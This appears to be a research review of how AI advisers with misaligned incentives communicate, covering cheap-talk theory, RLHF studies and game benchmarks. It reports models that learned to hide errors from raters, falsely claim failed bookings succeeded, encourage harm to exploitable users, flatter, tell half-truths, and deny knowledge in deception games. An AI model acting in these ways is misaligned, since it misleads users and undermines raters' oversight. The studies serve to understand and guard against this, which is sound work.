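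A detail that singles out just under 20% of patients is safer. To get the larger group treated, the AI would have to report that at least half of it needs treatment, which would be more than 40% of all patients. The AI can therefore affect only the small group. If the hospital weighs the best and worst cases by the probability that the AI is aligned or misaligned, its choice works out as follows:

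| Patients the detail singles out | Best case | Worst case | Optimal if the chance of misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None, because the AI gets no extra detail | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

The middle option is never the only best choice when fewer than a third of patients need treatment. The AI then cannot get the larger group treated anyway, so the hospital trusts the AI if it is more likely than not to be aligned.

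Fudenberg and Liang also let the hospital choose details based on how much they could reveal. If at most a third of patients need treatment and misalignment is neither very likely nor very unlikely, the best details could prove that a patient needs treatment but could never prove that the patient doesn't. The model covers a single decision and an AI that is either fully aligned or fully hostile. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment for future work.

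This remedy requires reliable figures for a whole population and control over the data, which a hospital or pension provider might have. An individual user has neither, and also has to describe themselves to get useful advice. If they withhold the fact that they need their money in six years, the assistant can't use it to tailor a recommendation, whether good or bad.

### Limiting how far an answer can move the user

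In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) model a user who limits the assistant's influence on the decision. With a known probability, the assistant is aligned and truthfully reports how likely something is. Otherwise it may report anything. The user can't rule out any form of misalignment, so they choose the decision rule that does best if a misaligned assistant's reports are as harmful as possible.

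When the question is whether something is true or false, the best rule is to accept reports within a certain range, the trust region, at face value. The user treats a report outside it as if it were at the nearest end. In one example, a doctor combines an AI's report with their own independent evidence to decide whether a patient needs more tests. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly and, for each source, every level of confidence is equally common, the lower end of the range for α above one-half is

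[√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / 2α

and the upper end is one minus this.

| Chance that the AI is aligned | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Suppose the AI reports a 95% chance that the patient is ill, while the doctor's own evidence suggests 30%. If the doctor takes the report at face value, the combined probability is 89%, so the doctor would order tests. If the AI has only a 75% chance of being aligned, the doctor should treat its report as 64%. The combined probability is then 43%, so the doctor should not order tests. If missing an illness is worse than an unnecessary test, the range shifts upwards and the doctor trusts high reports more.

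Extreme reports deserve less trust because an aligned AI rarely has near-conclusive evidence, while a misaligned one can do the most damage by claiming to have it. The doctor doesn't have to commit to the rule in advance. If misaligned AIs behaved in the most harmful way, a report of 95% would imply a 64% chance of illness, so following the rule would be the doctor's best response.

A user who faces a yes-or-no choice with no information of their own usually does best by either always following the assistant's advice or always ignoring it. Suppose buying the fund that suits 30% of users gains a user 0.5 if it suits them and loses 0.5 if it doesn't. Always following an aligned assistant gains 0.15 on average, while always following the most harmful one loses 0.35. The user should therefore follow the advice only if the assistant is at least 70% likely to be aligned.

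When there are more possible states, an assistant can be worth consulting even if it is much less likely to be aligned. With ten states, any chance of alignment above 10% can suffice, provided that the assistant's information is rich enough and the user's decision is sensitive to small changes in belief.

The advice to discount extreme reports is for Dworczak and Smolin's user, who has a single adviser and fears the worst from it. Hörner and Onuchic's user, who favours the more extreme of two plausible answers, is in a different situation. That user knows that one of two advisers is an expert and only has to work out which one, and the other, a quack, has nothing to gain from harming anyone.

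Users can be too suspicious of confident advice when they know the assistant's motive. If the assistant's maker earns money from every sale, a confident "don't buy" goes against the maker's interest, so the user has good reason to believe it. A rule that discounts confident "buy" and "don't buy" advice equally would ignore this information.

The easiest of these remedies for an ordinary user is to limit how much an answer can influence them. For example, someone can decide before asking not to put more than half their savings into stocks without a second source. Few people could calculate the right limit, though, because they would need to know how likely the assistant is to be aligned.

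Makers and other organisations that control an assistant's permissions may be able to find out more. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) considers a designer who commits to rules for how an AI system's reports and test results determine its permissions. It shows that, because the system can hide abilities but not fake them, the designer can do as well as if they knew its abilities and bias, provided that more capable systems are less biased. If more capable systems are more biased, the designer gains nothing by asking the system.

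## Training studies: what learning from user feedback rewards

In the models so far, the assistant uses the best strategy for its objective. Real assistants learn their strategies through training, often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare an assistant's answers and it learns to give more of the kinds they prefer.

### When raters see only part of what happened

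Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out which behaviour training rewards when the assistant knows everything that happened but the rater sees only part of it. The rater forms a belief about the rest and tends to prefer whichever result has the higher expected value under that belief. Let G be the true value of what the assistant did and G_obs the value the rater expects. With enough comparisons, training favours whatever maximises the average of G_obs, which is how good the work looks to the rater.

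The rater can err in either direction:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)  (overestimate)

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)  (underestimate)

An assistant shows *deceptive inflation* relative to some reference behaviour if it increases the average overestimate and its work looks better as a result. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces the average underestimate but does worse work, in effect giving up something of value to prove that it did well.

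Lang and colleagues compare the learned behaviour, which is the one that looks best to the rater, with the truly best behaviour. They assume that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. They prove that if the learned behaviour looks better to the rater than the truly best behaviour but is actually worse, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The average of G_obs minus the average of G equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference must be larger for the learned behaviour than for the best behaviour, because the learned behaviour looks better but is worse. The learned behaviour must therefore have a larger average overestimate, which is deceptive inflation, or a smaller average underestimate, which is overjustification.

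Their examples involve an assistant that installs software and a rater who reads only the log. Not trying to install a program is worth 0, a failure shown in the log is worth −5, and a failure whose error messages the assistant has suppressed is worth −6. When the program doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried or hid a failure. A rater who thinks these equally likely gives the log a rating of −3. This is higher than the −5 for a visible failure, so the assistant learns to suppress errors. If half of all installations fail, the rater overrates the result by 3 points half the time, or 1.5 on average. Suppressing errors is therefore a case of deceptive inflation, and it improves the assistant's rating as long as the rater is less than five-sixths sure that a missing program was a hidden failure.

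In the second example, the standard installation command records only errors, so a successful installation produces no output. Success and failure are equally likely, with success worth 5 and failure −1. The assistant can also produce a long log that proves success, but the rater finds the log a nuisance, which reduces the value of success to 4.

| What the assistant does | True value | How it looks if the rater thinks silence means success 10% of the time | How it looks at 90% |
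|---|---|---|---|
| Installs quietly | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs with a long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Training with a distrustful rater produces an assistant that writes the long log, which is overjustification, and training with a trusting rater produces one that does nothing. The quiet installation doesn't look best at any level of trust, because trying to install sometimes produces a visible error and doing nothing never does. An assistant that advises on funds could make the same two mistakes by leaving out an exit charge or by padding its answer with evidence the user didn't need.

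In the disclosure models, users interpret silence correctly because they know the assistant's strategy. Lang and colleagues show that a rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly would also give ratings that match the truth on average, but they call this case unrealistic.

Developers who know how raters interpret what they see could correct for it in training. In four small simulations where ordinary training chose the wrong action, this correction led to the right action in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the ratings didn't contain enough information to identify what the rater wanted, and more ratings of the same kind would not have helped.

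### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already received safety training and almost always behaved well. After each round of conversations, they retrained the model on the ratings.

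| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Conversations in which they had gone ahead | To leave out the bad consequences |
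| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking assistant's behaviour is an example of deceptive inflation, because the user can't see the error that the booking tool returns.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users give sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them while still advising everyone else properly. It identified these users from background information about their character, even when that information didn't describe them as gullible. In the persuasion models, easily persuaded users are worse off when the assistant can identify them, and here a model learned to do this through training without anyone asking for it.

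Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without the safety data, training often left those scores unchanged, including when only 2% of users were exploitable.

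The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, discard harmful conversations before training. The researchers tested four versions of this filter, and filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings. The model instead learned to raise doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A filter that looks for false statements is unlikely to catch a question like that.

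The researchers also let the trained therapy model write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so reading it would not have reliably exposed a motive.

No real people gave ratings in this study, and Williams and colleagues describe the risky-choice setting as unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, because only a small minority needs to give such ratings. They found similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Training over longer conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to be informative, so the study doesn't test Carroll and colleagues' prediction that an assistant that plans further ahead has more reason to change what users want. Paid raters should be harder to exploit individually, since the model usually knows nothing about the person who will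 rate it.

### Ratings given after the outcome

Later experiments tested trained models on people. Shoppers usually rate an assistant before finding out whether the purchase was any good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this timing matters. Its assistants, also small Llama models, advised simulated shoppers who needed a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and had to ask about it.

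Buying an item without the feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable item scored the lowest price of any such item divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. When a larger model rated each conversation as soon as it ended, training raised the ratings, but the shoppers' actual scores fell below zero. Training assistants to recommend restaurants and courses also raised ratings but reduced users' actual benefit.

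With *hindsight feedback*, the rater judges the conversation only after a simulation has worked out what the shopper would buy and how that would turn out. The assistant can still influence which product the shopper buys but not how good it turns out to be, so overselling it no longer brings any advantage. The simulation may contain errors as long as they don't depend on what the assistant said.

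The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other. Participants chose which questions to ask and received answers the models had generated beforehand.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning how the purchase turned out | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
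| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people rated the two assistants almost equally. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant, even though the first left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

Hindsight works well in this setting because anyone can check at once whether a television has an 8K screen. Someone saving for a flat won't know for six years how a fund has done, and even then may not be able to tell bad advice from bad luck. In the study with people, those who bought nothing received no further information, so ratings collected this way would not penalize an assistant for talking someone out of a good purchase, which the booking assistant learned to do.

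### Half-truths after training

Most of the same researchers then looked at what the shopping assistants had learned to say. In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), they varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product and recorded how often it claimed that the product had the feature the shopper wanted. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| What the assistant's data showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
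|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three cases are equally likely, then before training, a shopper who heard the claim could be 73% sure that the assistant's data supported it. After training, they could be only 39% sure, barely more than the 33% they could assume without asking. Training on immediate ratings had brought the assistant close to pooling.

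The model had not become confused about the products. The researchers estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers, and these estimates remained much more accurate than its claims. The paper's Bullshit Index, defined as one minus the absolute correlation between these estimates and the claims, rose by about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Training also made half-truths, a form of the selective disclosure described in the economic models, 57.8% more common in the shopping task. They became more harmful too. With the other kinds of misleading language held fixed, a half-truth reduced the shopper's score by 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards. The harm from unsupported claims hardly changed (0.58 before and 0.53 after), so half-truths went from about as harmful as unsupported claims to clearly more harmful.

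These figures depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as a half-truth. People who classified the same kinds of language agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, although the model matched the majority in 70% to 90% of cases. The effect was also much smaller outside the shop setting, where half-truths rose by 7.9% across 2,400 scenarios involving 100 kinds of assistant.

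### Learners in the cheap-talk game

The ratings in these experiments came from users who didn't allow for the assistant's incentives. Economists have also placed learning programs in Crawford and Sobel's game, where the user does allow for them. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, the assistant is a program that keeps a running estimate of how well each message works in each state:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest payoff

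Here α sets how quickly the program learns. The program usually sends the message with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. The user always knows the program's current behavior and responds as well as possible.

When the two sides want the same thing, babbling doesn't last. If a message happens to be slightly more common in one state, the user's response to it moves slightly towards that state. The message then works better in that state, so the program uses it more there. With 21 possible states, the program eventually provided at least 98% of the possible benefit in every simulation, even when it started by babbling. Full revelation was still rare, because the program sometimes sends messages at random. This makes the user treat every message with a little caution, and the program learns to exaggerate to offset that caution.

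The program never settles on any equilibrium when the bias is more than half the distance between neighbouring states. In simulations with biases of 10 and 20 points, it cycled, and both sides did better on average than in the best equilibrium.

The stock example shows how this is possible. Suppose the assistant has a different word for each share, and when the best share is 30%, it finds that the word for 35% works better. Once it switches, the user learns that this word covers both 30% and 35%, and lowers their response to it. The assistant then gains by using the word for 40% when the best share is 35%, and the same shift repeats at higher shares. Eventually the assistant uses the lowest word only in random trials. The user learns that this word carries no information, which makes it attractive when the best share is near the middle, and the cycle continues. The highest shares stay pooled,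 but at any moment most of the lower ones still have their own words.

In equilibrium, the assistant must have no incentive to exaggerate, which is possible only if its messages are vague. A learning program always has some incentive to exaggerate, but its exaggeration grows only gradually, and the user keeps correcting for it. Leaving the advice to such a program is therefore a form of commitment that benefits both the assistant's maker and the user.

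Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, found no such gain in simulations where both the sender and the receiver learn. Play converged to an equilibrium, and messages became less informative as the bias grew. At intermediate biases, they were about as informative as in the best or next-best equilibrium. The sender's learning alone does not explain the difference between the two studies, so the extra communication probably depends on the user keeping up with every change in the assistant's language. *The Algorithmic Advantage* suggests that communication could even collapse into babbling if the user adapts more slowly than the assistant. Most people would struggle to keep up, since they would have to work out what "a strong fund" meant after each update.

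### How often real training creates these rewards

In all these experiments, researchers specified the reward and observed which behaviour it produced. The raters in the language-model studies were simulated, and only the shopping study later tested its assistants on people. Such experiments can show that a certain reward is enough to produce flattery or half-truths, but not how often real assistants are trained with that reward.

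According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are more common among the original model's high-reward answers than among its answers overall. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to mistaken users agree with the mistake, but 40% of its highly rated answers do. Training towards the highly rated answers then makes the model more sycophantic, even though most of those answers are sound.

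Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether people preferred more agreeable answers in three sets of real human ratings. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects ratings from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

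The average hides a large difference between the two groups of raters in the cases that matter most, where users made moral claims that the researchers' grader judged invalid. In these cases, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Whether ratings reward flattery therefore depends heavily on who gives them and what they are asked to judge.

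Developers also use language models as raters, with written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with criteria that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a model trained with criteria that played those values down. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Values chosen at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Across 14 models, adding a profile of the user to the prompt, without any training, had a larger effect of 6.97 points.

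Many developers train a second model to predict people's ratings and then train the assistant on those predictions, so the assistant can exploit the second model's mistakes. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) trains language models to find comparisons that such predictors are likely to get wrong, so that people can judge those cases instead. In small experiments, the method found more errors than sampling from models without this training. It would not have helped the shoppers, because the problem was their own judgement.

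The most direct evidence comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. Instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, comes before preference training. The table shows sycophancy scores before and after preference training.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
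| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Flatters the user when giving personal advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The models were about as sycophantic after instruction tuning as at the end of training. The largest increase after instruction tuning, from 81.8% to 93.5% on the opinion test, came when OLMo 3 was further trained with rewards for correct answers to checkable problems. Yang and colleagues found that the four datasets that most strongly activated each model's internal representation of sycophancy all came from instruction tuning.

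This counts against the common assumption that sycophancy comes mainly from training on human preferences. It doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, where researchers deliberately made the rewards easy to exploit. The three models are small, and their developers trained them on curated comparisons. Neither Yang's group nor Bhattacharjee's had the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that companies collect from their own users. Williams and colleagues simulated this kind of feedback, and OpenAI partly blamed it for the update it withdrew in 2025.

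## Language models tested as strategic senders

In the training studies, models learned their objectives from ratings. Researchers can also write an objective into a trained model's prompt, which lets them set the bias exactly and compare the model's messages with an equilibrium.

### Eight models in Crawford and Sobel's game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models play the sender in the quadratic cheap-talk game. In every prompt, they gave the model ω to six decimal places, the bias b and the sender's payoff, and asked for one short message with no explanation. They used the same 200 values of ω at each of five biases, from 0 to 0.12. They wrote one neutral prompt, one instructing the model to maximise its own payoff, and one stating that accurate and honest communication was important. Including messages from some later variations, they collected 39,569 messages.

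The researchers used a statistical program in place of a human reader. It estimated the average ω behind each message from the logged messages and states, and this estimate served as the reader's action. The program stands in for a sophisticated user who has already seen how the assistant talks in many known states. The researchers then measured how much the action reveals about the state, on a scale from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation.

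| Bias b | The models' messages | Most informative equilibrium | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 | 4.5 |

As the theory predicts, the models' messages became less informative as the bias grew, but they stayed far more informative than in equilibrium. The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

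The models usually named ω + b rather than an interval. If the best share of stocks is 30% and the bias is 12 points, that means saying "42%". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers were within 0.002 of ω + b. That figure pools all three prompts, so the models must have added the bias even when the prompt asked for honesty. It is hard to say whether this counts as lying, because most messages were bare numbers, and "0.42" could mean either "the best share is 42%" or "choose 42%".

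### Why the inflated number gains nothing

As in the cheap-talk model, a sophisticated user will subtract the 12 points and believe 30%, so the inflated number serves the assistant's objective no better than an honest "30%". Only a naive user would believe it. Reporting ω + b isn't an equilibrium, because the assistant could gain by exaggerating further once the user discounts the report.

The equilibrium would have been worse for the sender, whose expected loss with two intervals at b = 0.12 is 0.0496, compared with 0.0144 when the reader learns ω exactly. In the theory, vagueness keeps messages credible to a reader who would otherwise discount them. The program works out what each message means from the record, so vagueness makes messages less precise without making them more credible.

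The high scores are therefore weak evidence that models put honesty ahead of their assigned objective, because full revelation was also the best way to pursue that objective against this reader. The models had no way of knowing that, however, since their prompts said only that a receiver would read the message and choose an action.

### Ability and inclination

In another version of the game, the prompt gave the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium. The four "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, often stated a correct interval. The other four almost never did. As a control, another prompt gave a number two higher than the true maximum, which no equilibrium can have. The table shows how often each model stated an interval from the true equilibrium, as a range over the four positive biases.

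| Model | Prompt gives the right number | Prompt gives an impossible number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four non-reasoning models | About 0% | 0% |

Only Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes ignored the impossible number and gave the true partition. GPT-5.5 used the number and sent labels such as "Interval 9". It may have done well with the right number because it worked out the equilibrium, or only because it can fill in a textbook formula with whatever number the prompt supplies. The formula is very likely in the training data of all these models.

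None of the reasoning models used the partition without the hint. Outside the game, they correctly stated both sides' ideal actions in 41 of 45 questions, so misunderstanding doesn't explain this. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the models have the ability but not the inclination. The evidence for the ability is stronger than the evidence for the lack of inclination, because the hint increased the sender's own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. A model strongly inclined to pursue its objective would therefore have had good reason not to use the partition.

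An error in the program that read the models' messages at first led to the opposite conclusion about what the models could do. The program took the first number in each message and put them all on one scale. That works for "0.42", but it turned "Interval 7" into 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" into 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval partition in 80% of its messages, but the program reported a sender with two intervals and a score of 0.170. When the researchers decoded each message format separately, the same messages gave six intervals and a score of 0.540.

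Nothing in the analysis looked wrong. The researchers now also search the raw text for stated intervals, which requires no fitted program. The basic result is just as fragile, because a reader that uses only a general numerical summary of each message's meaning cannot recover a value such as "0.42", so messages that reveal almost everything look like babbling.

### People also say more than the theory allows

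Cai and Wang tested a simpler version of the game on people, mostly UCLA students, in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003), published as *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2006). The sender saw one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent a message about it, and the reader chose an action from 1 to 9. Participants changed partners every round and earned money according to their points.

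| Bias, as a share of the range from 1 to 9 | Predicted correlation of number and message | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 15% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.39 |

As with the models, a larger bias made messages less informative, but by less than the theory predicts. At the largest bias, where babbling is the only equilibrium, the messages were still somewhat informative. Play did not move towards equilibrium in sessions of up to 31 rounds.

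Cai and Wang could assign about three-quarters of their participants to a few types. Some senders always told the truth, while others named the action they wanted the reader to take, as the language models did. This strategy is natural for a sender who has considered their own incentives but expects the reader to believe the message.

Human senders averaged 37 points at the largest bias, compared with 29 in equilibrium, while readers earned 66 instead of 72, because many readers trusted the messages more than they should have. A language model facing such readers would presumably gain too. The two studies don't overlap much, though. The models' largest bias was 12% of the range, so this benchmark doesn't show what they would say at a bias of 25% or more, where messages carry no information in equilibrium.

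### Games in which revealing is costly

In the party game the Chameleon, players can lose by saying too much. Four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know which word is the secret one but not who else knows it, and the fourth, the chameleon, knows only the list. Each player says one word, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The informed players win only if they identify the chameleon and the chameleon then fails to guess the secret word.

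Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had six models play 100 games each against copies of themselves. The informed players won between 0% and 11% of the time. They could have won 23% by giving uninformative clues and always voting for the first player. That player is the chameleon in one game in four, and a chameleon without useful clues guesses the secret word wrong 15 times in 16. GPT-5 found the chameleon in 64% of games but lost all of those games because the chameleon always guessed the word. In games between copies of GPT-4.1, the first informed player's clue alone was enough to guess the secret word about 85% of the time.

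Here the models revealed information that hurt their own chances of winning, and instructing them to reveal less barely helped. Llama 3.1 won 7% of its games when told to be cryptic, up from 6%. Karabag and colleagues then found a direction in the model's internal activity that tracked how revealing it had been told to be, and shifted the activity along it. After this change, caught chameleons guessed correctly 48% of the time, down from 86%. The informed players won 11% of games, still less than half the rate they would have achieved by revealing nothing. Choosing a word that informs the other players but not the chameleon is difficult, so these losses may reflect a lack of ability more than a preference for openness.

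Keeping quiet about a fact takes less skill, and newer models do it readily. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four models choose among four rooms. Three contain food, worth 2 points to a player who has a room alone, 1 each to two players who share, and nothing to a larger group. Anyone who enters the fourth loses a point, and only one player knows which room that is. Eight frontier models each took the informed role in 49 games. In 73% of the games, the informed player kept quiet about the dangerous room or steered others towards it. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

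This definition of deception is broad, since it includes silence. Grok mostly said nothing or endorsed a plan that sent another player into the bad room, while the two Claude models usually proposed that room to another player. Only one of the 392 games was classified under false statements about a room or about the player's own knowledge. The informed player also didn't need deception to do well. It got a food room to itself in 91% of games, with little difference between honest and deceptive play.

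Casey and colleagues then told all the players that one of them knew the dangerous room, without revealing which. The deception rate fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits Dye's disclosure model, in which silence is safe only while the reader can't be sure that the sender knows anything. But the announcement also raised the number of games with false statements from 1 to 42. In 39 of those, the informed player denied having the information when the others asked.

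How open or secretive a model is seems to vary with the situation. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tested whether models keep their announced commitments in repeated games. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke a commitment in the game Weakest Link, but broke them 61.9% of the time in another game, Volunteer.

### Persuading another model

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* took claims from four collections of human arguments and had a sender model argue for each claim to a receiver model. The receiver, a small Llama model, stated its position on a seven-point scale before and after the argument. The sender's payoff rose with the receiver's support for the claim, whether or not the claim was true.

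| Sender | Average shift after one message | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

The paper concludes that larger models persuade better. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama did hardly better than the 8-billion-parameter version. Training also matters, since reinforcement learning raised the three-round shift of a 3-billion-parameter Llama from 0.21 to 0.38.

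The choice of receiver made an even bigger difference. DeepSeek-R1 moved the Llama receiver by 0.23 points with one message and a Mistral receiver by 1.48. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model moved Mistral by 1.21, about five times as far as the best sender moved Llama. Each score depends on the pair of models tested and is weak evidence of how far either would move a person.

Bayesian persuasion also predicts which receivers a sender can gain from persuading. In the fund example, the gain grows as users' initial belief approaches the 50% they need to buy, and disappears above it. In the experiment, receivers with medium to high initial confidence in a claim generally moved the most. The smaller shifts among receivers with low confidence fit the theory well, but the larger shifts among those with high confidence fit it less clearly, although a seven-point scale leaves a fairly confident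 receiver some room to move up.

The senders in this experiment did not commit to a reporting rule, and the receiver did not know one. To test whether senders released information gradually, the researchers measured how similar their successive messages were. Larger models varied their messages more. This is consistent with a planned release of information, but it would also happen if larger models simply had more content to include.

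*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* comes closer to the theory, because its persuader describes a reporting rule in the conversation. For example, a car seller might tell the buyer to assume that if the car is bad, the seller will lie about it 80% of the time and tell the truth 20% of the time. One version of the method spells out the resulting probabilities and payoffs, and the other makes the same case in everyday language. When DeepSeek-V3.1 had the numbers for each scenario, other models accepted its proposal 98% of the time with the calculations, 83% with everyday language and 58% with a simple appeal. When it had to estimate the numbers itself, the rates were 87%, 96% and 84%, respectively.

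These rates don't show that the listeners were reasoning by Bayes' rule. In a separate test, listeners familiar with the theory accepted 80% of proposals with correct calculations and 56% with incorrect ones, so errors did matter. But they also accepted 75% of proposals whose calculations had nothing to do with the decision. Tripling the harm from a bad outcome cut acceptance of the calculated version from 96% to 31%, but acceptance of the everyday version fell only from 58% to 50%. A listener who weighed the consequences should have become much harder to convince in both cases.

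Training again mattered more than size. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 51% of the time with the calculated version, slightly less than with a simple appeal. After the researchers trained it on about 1,700 successful examples from DeepSeek, it succeeded 95% of the time. Very small models were also the easiest to persuade, so including them as listeners inflates the average success rate.

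Twenty-five AI researchers also compared the messages and preferred those based on the theory 63% of the time. Some said the calculations made the messages seem more authoritative, even when they hadn't checked the calculations. None of the researchers had to make a decision that affected them personally.

### When the reader can check some of the claims

*Verification Required* uses a game in which a sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, half of which can be checked. Every claim slightly lowers the sender's payoff, and the sender is penalized if a check exposes a false one. The reader has a limited number of checks, each of which lowers its own payoff, and must then estimate all the facts.

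In the table, omission is the share of the facts the sender left out, weighted by importance. Fabrication measures how far its claims about checkable facts departed from the truth, and exaggeration measures the same for uncheckable facts.

| Sender | Omission, 12 facts | Omission, 24 facts | Fabrication, 12 facts | Exaggeration, 12 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
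| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Four of the five models misstated both checkable and uncheckable facts, and three of those four were further from the truth on the uncheckable ones. The fifth, GPT-4.1 mini, made no false statements but left out about half of the information it had.

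All the models omitted more when there were more facts. With 12 facts, readers estimated missing items as only slightly below average, although disclosure models imply that they should assume the worst to discourage omission. With 24, three of the readers did not discount missing items at all, and two of those three were slightly too generous. Giving missing facts some benefit of the doubt is reasonable when claims cost money, but treating them as average weakens the pressure to disclose.

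To isolate the effect of checking, the researchers reran the game with Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the reader. When they removed all checks and claim costs, fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply. When they instead showed the reader the true value of anything the sender mentioned, fabrication almost disappeared, but Grok left out more and disclosed mainly favourable facts. The reader's estimates were most accurate when it saw the true values and least accurate when there were no checks or claim costs. These results match the theory in direction, but they come from a single pair of models.

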